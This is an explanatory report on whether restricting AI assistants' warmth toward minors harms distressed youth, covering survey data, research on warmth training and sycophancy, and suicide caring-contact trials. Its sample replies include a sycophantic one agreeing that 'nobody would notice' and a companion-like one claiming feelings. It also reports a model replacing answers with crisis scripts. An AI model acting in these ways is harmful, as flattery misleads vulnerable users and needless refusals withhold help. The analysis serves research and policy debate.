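# Could withholding warmth from minors harm at-risk youth who tell an AI assistant they are in distress?

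## The question and the argument behind it

Many people who use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are under 18, and some of them write about distress, including thoughts of suicide. Developers and lawmakers worry that children will come to depend on assistants for comfort, and they have begun to limit how friendly an assistant may be with a minor. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens has such rules, and 16 American states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature. These limits raise the concern that a colder assistant might harm the young people who most need a kind reply.

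A 15-year-old might tell a general-purpose AI assistant that they do not want to be here any more, when its developer has instructed it not to act like a friend to minors. The assistant could show concern, ask what is going on and whether the user is thinking about suicide, and keep the conversation open while helping them reach a person. Or it could give the number of a crisis line, say that it is a computer program and cannot discuss the subject, and stop there. The two replies differ mostly in warmth, meaning wording that shows concern for the user and takes the feeling seriously. Withholding warmth means answering distress with a refusal, a fixed script or a deliberately impersonal tone when a concerned reply was possible. An instruction against posing as a friend does not strictly require the colder reply, but a cautious developer could understandably end up with it.

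### How many young people turn to chatbots for support

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a March 2026 survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, found that 67% had used a chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12.

Estimates of how many young people go to an AI assistant for support run from 12% to nearly 60%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers asked. In *How Teens Use and View AI*, a Pew Research Center survey, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked about emotional support or advice. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) asked about advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, which is easier to say yes to. Common Sense Media asked about discussing feelings or personal problems. Youth Endowment Fund's *One in four teens turn to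 AI chatbots for mental health support* covers England and Wales. The Jed Foundation (2026), an American suicide-prevention charity, asked the broadest question, which was whether students used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. Students who said yes could have talked about the sadness at length or just used AI as a distraction from it. The charity's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) describes a survey of people aged 13 to 24 that it worked on with the company Surgo Health.

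| Source | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McClain and colleagues | US, ages 13–17, autumn 2025 | Emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| The Jed Foundation, with Surgo Health | US, ages 13–24, only those reporting mental health struggles | Generative AI for mental health support | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues | US, ages 12–21, November 2025 | Chatbot advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
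| Youth Endowment Fund | England and Wales, ages 13–17 | Chatbots for mental health support in the past year | 25% |
| Common Sense Media | US, ages 9–17, March 2026, only those who use AI | Discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% (about 32% of all children surveyed) |
| The Jed Foundation, school survey | Students in 21 US schools and districts in its own programmes, October 2025 to April 2026 | Any AI use when sad, stressed or lonely | Nearly 60% |

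The two 12% figures cover different groups, all teenagers and young people who were already struggling, so the match is a coincidence. Use is also rising fast enough that these surveys soon go out of date. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), its summary of the McBain study, gives 13.1% for a similar survey a year earlier. None of the figures shows how many young people told a chatbot that they were thinking of suicide, which would be the most useful number to have.

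Among children who use AI, lonely children are more likely to talk to it about their feelings. In the Common Sense Media survey, 45% of AI users who felt lonely at least some of the time had done so, compared with 31% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely. Asked where they would go first with feelings or personal problems, 56% of children chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. But among children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, 16% chose a chatbot.

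The best source on why young people turn to AI is Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026), which draws on interviews with 30 people aged 14 to 22. They did not want to burden friends who had troubles of their own. They expected no judgement from a chatbot, and they felt that it took them seriously. It answered at once, at any hour. Some wanted a neutral view of a quarrel, and some wanted more concrete advice than their parents gave. One young man described a night when he felt empty and "didn't have anyone to talk to". Thirty interviews cannot show how common each reason is, but they show that warmth is only part of the attraction. An assistant with an impersonal tone could still answer at four in the morning and suggest a breathing exercise, but young people would probably lose the sense of being taken seriously. One young woman said she could not count on that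 from her best friend, who sometimes treated her worries as a joke.

### Terms and statistics

Suicide researchers use separate terms for things that people often conflate in everyday speech. Suicidal ideation is thinking about ending one's life, with or without a plan. A suicide attempt is a non-fatal, self-inflicted act with some intent to die. Self-harm is any non-fatal, self-inflicted act, whatever the intent, so a count of self-harm includes suicide attempts as well as acts with no intent to die. Disclosure means telling someone, or an assistant, about distress, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Help-seeking means turning to a person or service that can help, such as a parent, a friend, a counsellor or a crisis line. The 15-year-old has made a disclosure but has not yet reached anyone who could come to them in person.

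Deaths are the outcome that matters most, but most trials are far too small to measure an effect on them. If one untreated person in a thousand would die by suicide within a year and a treatment halved that risk, a trial would need roughly 47,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. If 10% of untreated people would make an attempt and the treatment halved that instead, about 430 people in each arm would be enough. So researchers mostly measure attempts, episodes of self-harm or scores on a scale of ideation, and readers have to judge how much a change in those implies about deaths. Ideation is especially weakly linked to deaths, because most people who think about suicide never attempt it.

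Results often come as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the share of people who experience it divided by the share who do not, so a share of 20% gives odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another:

OR = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

where p₁ and p₀ are the two groups' shares. A value of 1 means no difference. In a trial of a treatment, a value below 1 for suicide attempts means lower odds of an attempt among the people who received it.

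McBain and colleagues found that females had 2.10 times the odds of males of using chatbots for mental health advice, after adjusting for age and other characteristics. The ratio of the shares is smaller than the ratio of the odds, though the two are nearly the same when an event is rare. If 13.5% of males had used a chatbot this way, their odds would be 0.156. The odds for females would then be 0.328, which corresponds to a share of about 25%, or 1.8 times the male share. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.36 to 3.23, which is roughly the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated the survey many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference between females and males, and the whole interval is above 1, so chance alone is a poor explanation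 for the gap.

### The argument that withholding warmth does harm

The case against a colder assistant has five premises:

1. Supportive human contact lowers suicidal behaviour.
2. An assistant's warmth can do part of the same work.
3. A colder reply makes a young person less likely to say more or to seek help.
4. The emotional dependence that warmth may cause is a smaller harm, or there are other ways to prevent it.
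5. Rules against dependence in practice remove the warmth that matters.

Emotional dependence here means reliance on an assistant for comfort that the user finds hard to stop, or that replaces human support.

The first premise draws on trials in which people received short messages of concern after a suicidal crisis. Humans sent those messages, and the second premise extends the result to a machine, which is a big leap. Caring messages may work because they show that somebody remembered the recipient, in which case a kind message from a program would offer little.

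The argument can still hold in a weaker form without that step. Even if an assistant's warmth comforts nobody, a cold reply would do harm if it led the 15-year-old to close the app and say nothing to anyone, because it would end the one conversation in which a parent's name or a crisis line might have come up. This version needs only the last three premises. It is also easier to test, because researchers can vary the tone of a reply and see what people do next. A trial large enough to show whether a chatbot's tone changes the number of suicide attempts would be hard to run.

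Premise 4 compares harms that fall on different people over different stretches of time. Dependence, if warmth causes it, would build up over weeks or months and could affect a great many children to some degree. Few children are harmed because they disclose distress and don't get help, but the harm to them may be severe and happen within a single night. Someone who thinks dependence is the larger problem overall could therefore still want a warm reply in a crisis, and use time limits or a ban on romantic role-play to address the risk from everyday use.

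Premise 5 concerns how developers implement a rule. A ban on claiming to be a child's friend still allows an assistant to write that it is sorry the child is in so much pain. If developers implement the ban that narrowly, the argument is not an objection to it. The argument applies only when a rule is so broad, or the penalty for breaking it so frightening, that developers remove expressions of concern as well as claims of friendship.

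### The opposing argument

People who favour limits on warmth consider the same lonely teenager but expect warmth to make things worse. They fear that it will lead the young people most at risk to confide only in a machine, and that other people will take longer to find out about their distress.

A good deal of evidence fits this. The Jed Foundation's *AI Can Be A Bridge To Care* reports that 65% of the young people in the Surgo Health survey who had used AI for their mental health did so because they had no one they trusted to confide in. For about a third, AI was the only source of support. In the McBain study, 63.3% of those who had sought a chatbot's advice had told nobody about it. A listener who is always available and always agreeable may also make young people less inclined to look for another. A teenager in the Hopelab interviews asked of such a listener, "why would you go talk to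 somebody who might disagree with you?" A young woman told Caroline Figueroa, a Harkness Fellow who interviewed 48 people aged 14 to 22 with colleagues at Hopelab and Stanford, that she might be more comfortable speaking up about her feelings if she could not "hide behind a robot".

MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* (2026) reports, from the Surgo Health survey, that when people consulted a chatbot because they were struggling, it did not suggest professional help 41% of the time. Common Sense Media's figure is higher. It found that 61% of the children who had discussed feelings or personal problems had never received information from a chatbot about where to find support. This is weaker evidence, because many of those children may have had ordinary troubles that didn't need a referral.

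In *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support*, three clinicians from UMass Chan Medical School warn that chatbots often let a worrying conversation continue even after giving a crisis line's number, and that safeguards tend to weaken as a conversation gets longer. If warmth keeps a teenager typing, it also exposes them to those weaker safeguards. The article opens with an imaginary girl who cannot sleep for worry about a friend, chats with an AI app for 20 minutes at 2 a.m., and calms down enough to sleep. That is a fairly good outcome for her, but a suicidal teenager who falls asleep the same way may be in just as much danger the next morning, and no adult will know. On this view, a less soothing reply that gets the teenager to wake a parent is better.

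None of this shows that warmth causes the harm. In the Jed Foundation's school survey, students who used AI when in distress reported more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. But Kayla Anderson, who leads the charity's research, told NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that the data cannot show whether AI use contributes to poor mental health or whether students already in distress turn to AI. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, said in the same report that preliminary research points to effects in both directions. JCOTS found little evidence so far that the design of chatbots causes emotional harm across the population. It recommended legislation anyway because it considered the harms to some users too severe to wait for proof.

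Much of the dispute depends on what the 15-year-old would have done without a warm reply. A teenager who would have gone to a parent has lost something by getting warmth from the assistant instead, but for one who would have told no one, the reply may have been the only chance to reach them. The finding that 65% had no one they trusted could describe teenagers whom a chatbot is keeping from human help or teenagers who had no human help within reach. The McBain study offers one sign that chatbots do not simply replace professional care. Young people who had spoken with a physician about their mental health in the previous six months were more likely than others to have asked a chatbot for advice (odds ratio 1.89, confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). But few users tell anyone, so many of those physicians probably do not know about the chatbot use.

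## What counts as warmth, and what does not

Whether a warm reply would help or harm the 15-year-old depends partly on what "warm" means. The word covers at least seven things an assistant can do in a conversation, and people who argue about it often mean different ones.

An assistant can make a reply warm by acknowledging the user's feeling, validating it and expressing concern. Acknowledging a feeling, for instance by telling the user that they sound exhausted, shows that their message got through and lets them correct a misreading. Validating a feeling means saying that it makes sense, as in "Anyone would feel lonely after a month like that." It does not require endorsing a belief, as "you're right that nobody likes you" does. Expressing concern tells the user that what happens to them matters, often through a question such as whether they are safe tonight.

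Affectionate words, such as "sweetheart", make a reply more intimate but add little else, and an assistant can use them while ignoring everything the user said. Claims to have feelings or to be the user's friend are relational language, which presents the assistant as a companion. They may make a lonely teenager feel less alone, but nobody can currently verify them. Inviting the user to come back prolongs the contact. The assistant might ask to hear how a talk with their mother went, or it might ask for a promise to return tomorrow. Agreeing with whatever the user says is sycophancy, which can feel supportive but requires no concern for the user.

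Nearly all of these can exist without the others. A paramedic can show concern for a stranger without claiming to be their friend, and a flatterer can agree with people without caring about them. The main exception is validation, because an assistant can hardly validate a feeling without acknowledging it.

### Five replies to one message

Suppose the 15-year-old writes, "I don't want to be here any more. Nobody would even notice." The second sentence is a belief, and probably a false one, so an assistant can take the feeling seriously without accepting the belief. Five possible replies are:

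- A (refusal): "I can't talk about this subject. Is there something else I can help you with?"
- B (hotline script only): "If you are thinking about suicide, call or text 988 to reach the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. In an emergency, call 911."
- C (concerned, and plain about being an AI): "I'm really sorry. It sounds as if you're in a lot of pain, and anyone who felt that invisible would be hurting. I'm an AI, so I can't be there with you, but I can keep talking while we find someone who can. Are you thinking about suicide? Is there an adult nearby? You can also call or text 988 right now."
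- D (companion-like, with claimed feelings): "Sweetheart, that breaks my heart. You must be hurting so much. I'd notice, and I'd miss you terribly. You'll always have me. Promise you'll come back and talk to me tomorrow?"
- E (sycophantic): "Honestly, you're probably right. Most people are too wrapped up in themselves to notice anyone, and you're more perceptive than they are for seeing it."

| | A | B | C | D | E |
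| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledges the feeling | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Validates the feeling | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Expresses concern | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Uses affectionate words | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Claims feelings or friendship | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Invites the user to come back | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Agrees with the user's belief | No | No | No | No | Yes |
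| Points to human help | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A and B both withhold warmth, though B at least gives the teenager somewhere to turn for help. D is warm and disputes the belief that nobody would notice, but only by saying that the assistant would. It never asks about suicide or mentions another person. E is probably the worst of the five, and it contains no warmth. People who cite replies like E as a reason to make assistants colder are objecting to agreement, which an assistant could give just as readily in a flat tone.

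The boundaries are less clear than the table makes them look. "I'm really sorry" in reply C literally reports a feeling, though most readers would take it as courtesy. The difference between validation and agreement can also be very small. NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* (2025) quotes a lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide. They allege that when he told ChatGPT that life was meaningless, it answered that this mindset "makes sense in its own dark way". Telling him that his pain made sense would have been validation, but the alleged reply endorsed his belief that life was meaningless.

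Readers seem to notice the difference between support and agreement, at least in calmer situations. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, asked about 1,000 people to rate an assistant's replies to someone in a conflict, at work or in private life. The replies ranged from critical, through neutral and mildly supportive, to flattering and then gushing. People rated the critical replies least warm and, in most settings, the mildly supportive ones warmest. Ratings of both warmth and trust fell once the assistant began to flatter, but in personal relationship conflicts the warmth ratings partly recovered for the gushing replies. This is a little worrying, since a distressed teenager's troubles are often of this kind.

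Chatbots that offer more comfort can also agree with the user either more or less. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared chatbots in the role of a friend or a therapist with the same chatbots in no special role. Chatbots in both roles did more to soothe the user. Those in the friend role also endorsed the user's view more and tried less often to suggest another way of seeing things, while those in the therapist role endorsed it less and suggested alternatives more often.

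### How adolescents and parents judged two styles

The most direct evidence on how young people view relational language comes from *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), a University of Denver study of 284 American pairs of a parent and a child aged 11 to 15. Each parent and child read two short conversations between a student and a chatbot, in random order. In both, classmates had ignored the student's ideas for a group project, and the chatbot encouraged the student to tell the group how that felt. The researchers generated the conversations with GPT-4.5 and kept them close in length, at 175 and 179 words.

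The relational chatbot wrote that it hated what had happened, that it cared and would always be there to listen, and that it was proud of the student. The transparent chatbot said that AI does not experience feelings and wrote in general terms about what many students go through. But it still acknowledged and validated the student's feelings: "It makes sense to feel left out when ideas aren't acknowledged." It was therefore much kinder than replies A and B. Of the five replies, it is most like C, but it lacks C's first-person concern.

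Among adolescents, 66.8% preferred the relational chatbot, 13.8% preferred the transparent one and 19.4% liked both equally. Most parents, choosing for their child, also preferred the relational chatbot (53.4%), but they were about twice as likely as adolescents to prefer the transparent one (28.8%), and 17.8% liked both equally. The adolescent percentages leave out 31 adolescents who were unsure or did not want to talk to either chatbot. Including them lowers the share who preferred the relational chatbot to about 60%.

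The adolescents also rated each chatbot from 1 to 5:

| Average rating by adolescents | Relational | Transparent | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likability | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

Kim and colleagues concluded that adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful, because the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant (P = 0.082). For designers of assistants for minors, this suggests that a chatbot can drop its claims of friendship and keep most of its practical value.

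"Similarly" makes the helpfulness ratings sound a little closer than they were, though. The gap in helpfulness is larger than the gap in trust, which was statistically significant, and whether the helpfulness gap is significant depends on how the analysis adjusted for the adolescents' characteristics. A plain paired comparison would find a clear difference, since the gap is at least three times its standard error. It is safer to say that adolescents rated both chatbots as helpful and the relational one as somewhat more helpful.

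Adolescents who preferred the relational style tended to have weaker relationships and more distress. The study used scales on which the reference population averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10. Family relationships, as parents described them, averaged 46.6 among adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot and 51.9 among those who preferred the transparent one. Anxiety averaged 51.3 in the relational group and 44.9 in the transparent group, and stress averaged 55.8 and 51.6. Peer relationships were weaker in the relational group than among those who liked both styles. Depressive symptoms, which parents also reported, showed no clear difference.

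The children who preferred the relational chatbot had an anxiety score of 51.3, which is about average, while the 35 or so who preferred the transparent one were unusually calm. The difference in anxiety therefore doesn't show that troubled children prefer the relational chatbot. The study does support the concern that relational language appeals more to children with less support at home, though the gap is only about half a standard deviation.

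The study also did not test responses to a crisis. Participants read an invented conversation about an everyday problem, and none of them talked to a chatbot about their own troubles. A preference stated after a few minutes' reading does not measure attachment, which has to be studied in experiments with repeated use. The relational version combined several behaviours, including claimed feelings, praise, promises and stronger sympathy, so the study can't show which of them adolescents liked. Even the student's lines differed, with "Today was awful" in one version and "Today wasn't good" in the other. The study left out an obvious condition, a chatbot that expresses concern in the first person and is plain about being an AI, as in reply C.

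### Training models to be warmer

A separate objection to warmth is that it makes models less accurate. The main evidence is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study that trained five models to be warmer. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained the models further on the rewritten replies, a method called supervised fine-tuning. The five models, all from 2024, ranged from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o.

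The team tested each model before and after warmth training on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap widened to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When users stated a wrong belief, the warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals, mostly by agreeing with the belief. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

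The team also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral) to check whether any extra training would have done the same damage. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, with changes ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. The warm models refused harmful requests as often as before, and nearly all of them kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Warmth training seems to have affected the models' knowledge less than their readiness to contradict people.

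"Warm" had a broad meaning in this experiment. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes the instructions that GPT-4o followed. These included validating the user's feelings and offering reassurance, which reply C could contain. They also included writing in the voice of the user's "closest and most supportive friend" and using a tone that suggested an ongoing relationship, which is closer to reply D. Because the training combined all of these, the experiment cannot show whether concern alone would have made a model less accurate.

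For a young person in crisis, the result on sadness is the most worrying. "Nobody would even notice" is a sad message that contains a false belief, the kind of message on which the warm models did worst. A developer who trained for C in this way might get a model that drifts towards E. The main tests used questions with checkable answers, so applying the results to beliefs about oneself takes some extrapolation, though Ibrahim and colleagues also found early signs that the warm models were too quick to side with users who asked for personal advice. Mistakes may also be harder to spot in a friendly voice. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State study in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong.

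### Whether a model can be both warm and accurate

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues published the most direct reply to the Oxford study, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that the damage came mostly from the training data, because the conversations in it were unlike the tests. They rebuilt the Oxford dataset at about ten times the size and trained three small models on it. One version of the data kept ChatGPT's original replies, a second made them all warm, and a third varied the tone with the subject. The original replies did as much harm as the warm ones, and often more. On a mathematics test, one model fell from 82% to 55% after training on the original replies and to 59% after training on the warm ones.

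This weakens the Oxford result but doesn't overturn it. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained models on the same conversations in a cold tone, and accuracy held up. These models were larger than those in the reply and had far less extra training, which may explain the disagreement.

Shi and colleagues then built a smaller training set that resembled the tests more closely, and most of the losses from warm training disappeared. The one exception was a test of whether a model stands by its own beliefs under pressure, where uniformly warm training lowered all three models' scores by 9 to 23 points. When the training used warmth only for emotional support and a firm or direct tone elsewhere, two models lost 6 and 8 points and the third gained 20. After every kind of training, the models still agreed with the user's stated views about nine times in ten or more on a test of sycophancy.

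The researchers also found a case of misplaced caution. When they added emotional remarks to medical questions, one of the untrained models sometimes gave crisis resources, as in reply B, instead of answering the question, and its accuracy fell from 43% to 29%.

*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers some evidence that training can separate warmth from compliance with unsafe requests. Each trait corresponds roughly to a direction in a model's internal activations. If the two directions overlap, pushing the model towards warmth also pushes it towards compliance. The paper's method reduced this overlap more than ordinary warmth training did in three of four models. The resulting models were warmer and safer than the originals, but scored modestly lower on a general knowledge test.

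More recent models can manage much of this with instructions alone. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in simulated conversations where a user keeps pressing for agreement. It scored sycophancy separately from "calibrated validation", which means acknowledging what the user shared without exaggerating it or overriding the user's choices. With an ordinary prompt, the models gave in to the user in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to test whether they would, but most of them rarely ignored the user's feelings.

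A prompt that put accuracy first sharply reduced sycophancy in all eight models but made them all worse at validation. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate fell from 64% to 7%, while its validation failures rose from 5.5% to 42%. The researchers then wrote a prompt that called for both firmness and proportionate warmth, and tested it on four models. Sycophancy fell by about half or more, and validation failures stayed at 2 or fewer out of 110 conversations. The researchers had tuned this prompt against their own scoring rules, so the results probably overstate how well it works. Even so, the four models were considerably firmer while still acknowledging how the user felt.

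The accuracy-prompt experiment also shows that a developer could easily make an assistant cold by accident. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave four models a three-sentence instruction to be accurate, three became worse at acknowledging feelings. Two of the four still became worse when the instruction explicitly allowed warmth.

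## Caring contact after a suicidal crisis: what the trials show

The argument's first premise is that supportive human contact lowers suicidal behaviour. The closest tests are trials of caring contacts, which are short messages of concern that clinicians or researchers send to people over months after a suicidal crisis. Recipients don't have to do anything in response, and most of the messages contain no therapy and little or no advice, so if they work, the contact itself is probably responsible. The evidence that they reduce suicide attempts is fairly encouraging, but the evidence on deaths is inconclusive, and very few trials included minors.

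### The San Francisco letters

Jerome Motto, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, ran the founding trial. Motto and Bostrom (2001) report its design and 15 years of results in *A randomized controlled trial of postcrisis suicide prevention*. Between 1969 and 1974, the researchers identified 3,005 people admitted to one of nine psychiatric inpatient units in a depressive or suicidal state. Research staff interviewed each patient for two to four hours. When the team followed up 30 days after discharge, 1,939 people had started treatment and continued it, while 843 had refused it or dropped out. The other 223 had died, could not be found or did not reply.

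Only the 843 people who had turned down or abandoned other help entered the trial. Motto's team randomly assigned 389 of them to receive letters and 454 to receive no further contact. The participants were about 33 years old on average.

The letters came from the person who had interviewed the patient in hospital. They were short, and the staff typed each one individually and varied the wording. In one example, the staff wrote that it had been a while since the patient was at the hospital, that "we hope things are going well for you", and that they would be glad to get a note. If a patient wrote back, the next letter responded to what they had said. The researchers took care never to ask for information or suggest that the patient do anything. They sent 24 letters over five years: monthly for four months, every two months for the next eight months, and every three months for the last four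 years.

About a quarter of the recipients replied positively, and 11 asked the researchers to stop. One recipient called the letter-writer "the most persistent son of a bitch I've ever encountered" and took the persistence as proof of sincerity.

| Years after discharge | Suicides, letters (389 people) | Suicides, no letters (454 people) | Running total, letters | Running total, no letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
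| 1 | 4 | 10 | 4 (1.0%) | 10 (2.2%) |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 (1.8%) | 16 (3.5%) |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 (2.3%) | 19 (4.2%) |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 11 (2.8%) | 21 (4.6%) |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 15 (3.9%) | 21 (4.6%) |
| 6 to 10 | 4 | 4 | 19 (4.9%) | 25 (5.5%) |
| 11 to 15 | 6 | 1 | 25 (6.4%) | 26 (5.7%) |

For the first two years, the suicide rate in the letters group was about half the rate in the other group. Seven people in the letters group died by suicide in that time, compared with about 14 if the rates had been equal. The best-known result in this field is therefore based on a difference of about seven deaths.

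Motto and Bostrom report a p-value of 0.043 for those two years, using a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the direction the researchers predicted. The more usual two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.09, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Over the full five years, the difference was not significant.

The gap later closed. After the second year, 18 people in the letters group died by suicide, compared with 10 in the other group. Motto and Bostrom think the protection faded as the letters became less frequent and then stopped. The timing fits only loosely, because the gap began to narrow in year 5, when letters were still arriving every three months. Too few people died to tell whether the letters delayed some deaths without preventing them or the early gap was partly luck.

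The way the researchers counted the letters group is a little worrying. They included everyone they had "contacted at all" but do not explain what happened to anyone they assigned to letters and never reached. Leaving those people out would help explain why the two groups are so uneven, since a fair coin would split 843 people this unevenly only about one time in 40. It would also make the letters look better than they were, because people who cannot be traced seem to be at high risk. Among the 223 people the team could not classify, 15.7% died by suicide within five years, though that group includes some who died in the first month.

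The patients who accepted treatment had a higher suicide rate than either group in the trial, at 6.2% over five years. Motto and Bostrom suggest that these patients were more severely ill. A non-randomised comparison of people who got help with people who did not would therefore have made treatment look dangerous. The same problem affects surveys that compare young people who confide in chatbots with those who don't.

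### Postcards in Australia and Iran

In *Postcards from the EDge project*, Carter, Clover and colleagues (2005) used eight postcards instead of letters, sending them in sealed envelopes over 12 months. Their trial in Newcastle, Australia, included 772 people aged 16 or over whom a hospital service had treated for self-harm. The researchers randomly assigned 378 to postcards plus usual care and 394 to usual care alone. They asked only the postcard group for consent, and did so after assignment. They still counted the 76 people who refused the postcards as part of that group, which probably made the postcards look slightly less effective than they were.

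The team followed the same people for five years in *Postcards from the EDge* (Carter, Clover and colleagues, 2013).

| Outcome | Postcards (378 people) | Usual care (394 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with a repeat episode within 12 months | 57 (15.1%) | 68 (17.3%) |
| Repeat episodes within 12 months | 101 | 192 |
| People with a repeat episode within 5 years | 94 (24.9%) | 107 (27.2%) |
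| Repeat episodes within 5 years | 252 | 484 |
| Deaths by suicide within 5 years | 5 | 6 |

The postcard group had about half as many repeat episodes as the usual-care group, but nearly as many people had at least one. The difference in episodes came from a small number of women who harmed themselves repeatedly. In the first year, women with three or more repeat episodes accounted for 125 episodes in the usual-care group and 31 in the postcard group. Everyone else had 67 episodes in the usual-care group and 70 in the postcard group, so the postcards made no visible difference for most participants.

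A result like this could arise if chance put a few very frequent repeaters in the usual-care group. One participant in that group had 19 readmissions over the five years. Women also made up 74% of the usual-care group and 62% of the postcard group. That imbalance can't fully explain the result, because women in the postcard group had about half as many episodes each as women in the usual-care group. In both groups, 17% of people had an earlier admission for self-harm.

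The gap kept widening for four years after the last postcard, with 292 further episodes in the usual-care group and 151 in the postcard group. Either eight postcards had a remarkably long effect or the groups differed from the start in ways the researchers did not measure. The postcard group also had about a third fewer psychiatric hospital admissions, though again the share of people with any admission hardly differed. The postcards cost less than 15 Australian dollars per person, so even a small real effect would have been worth the money.

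Hassanian-Moghaddam, Sarjami and colleagues (2011), in *Postcards in Persia*, ran a much larger trial in Tehran, with 2,300 people admitted to a hospital after self-harm. The cards had mostly floral pictures and carried advice and inspirational messages, and each recipient got an extra one for their birthday. After 12 months a psychologist interviewed 2,113 of the participants, nearly all by telephone. In the postcard group, 29.0% reported suicidal thoughts during the year, compared with 41.7% of the control group, and 31 people (3.0%) reported a suicide attempt, compared with 55 (5.1%). Unlike in Newcastle, fewer people made an attempt, so a few people with many attempts could not have produced the result. In a follow-up with the same title, the researchers found that the share reporting an attempt in the second year was still 31% lower in the postcard group.

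These results depend on what participants told an interviewer who knew which group they were in. People who had received a year of kind cards may have been reluctant to report that they had felt suicidal anyway. Hospital records confirmed 16 of the attempts, 9 in the postcard group and 7 in the control group. These are too few to show that the cards failed, but they don't support the interview results either. The researchers also lost touch with more of the postcard group (107 people) than of the control group (80). They calculated that the result for attempts would stop being significant if the missing people in the two groups had fared slightly differently. The result for suicidal thoughts was much less sensitive to this. Nine participants died from any cause, seven of them in the postcard group, a difference that chance could easily produce.

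Follow-up care in Tehran was generally poor, and 1,529 of the people interviewed had received no outpatient care. Motto's participants also had no treatment, at least at the start. Caring contacts may help most when the recipient has little other support. That would matter for young people who have told only a chatbot about their distress, but two trials are weak evidence, and the Newcastle patients had access to a good hospital service.

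Hassanian-Moghaddam and colleagues also discuss a New Zealand trial of six postcards, whose results they consider equivocal. The New Zealand researchers planned to recruit 700 people but stopped at 327, because the postcard group was making far fewer visits to psychiatric emergency services. They later found that this group had also had fewer episodes of self-harm in the year before the trial. After they adjusted for that, the evidence for a difference in visits was much weaker (p = 0.04).

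### Texts, emails and letters to soldiers and veterans

In a trial published in 2019, Katherine Comtois of the University of Washington and her colleagues tested caring text messages on 658 American soldiers and Marines at risk of suicide. Everyone received standard military health care, and half also received texts from a clinician over 12 months. Service members could reply, and the exchanges were often a few friendly lines about how the day was going.

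The Military Suicide Research Consortium's *Military Continuity Project (MCP)* reports that the texts did not reduce either main outcome, which were current suicidal thoughts at 12 months and the number of suicide risk events (hospital admissions and medical evacuations). Two other outcomes looked better. Over the year, 80% of the texted group had some suicidal thoughts, compared with 88% of the others, and 9% attempted suicide, compared with 15%.

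Task & Purpose's *Your supportive texts to your battle buddy actually help prevent military suicide* gives the counts behind the last figure: 21 attempts among 233 people and 34 among 228. The headline overstates this evidence. A simple two-tailed comparison of the counts gives a p-value of almost exactly 0.05, and about 30% of participants had dropped out by the final assessment. When a trial finds no effect on its main outcomes, favourable results on other outcomes are more likely than usual to be flukes. Still, the odds of an attempt fell by roughly as much as in Tehran, which makes the result a little more believable.

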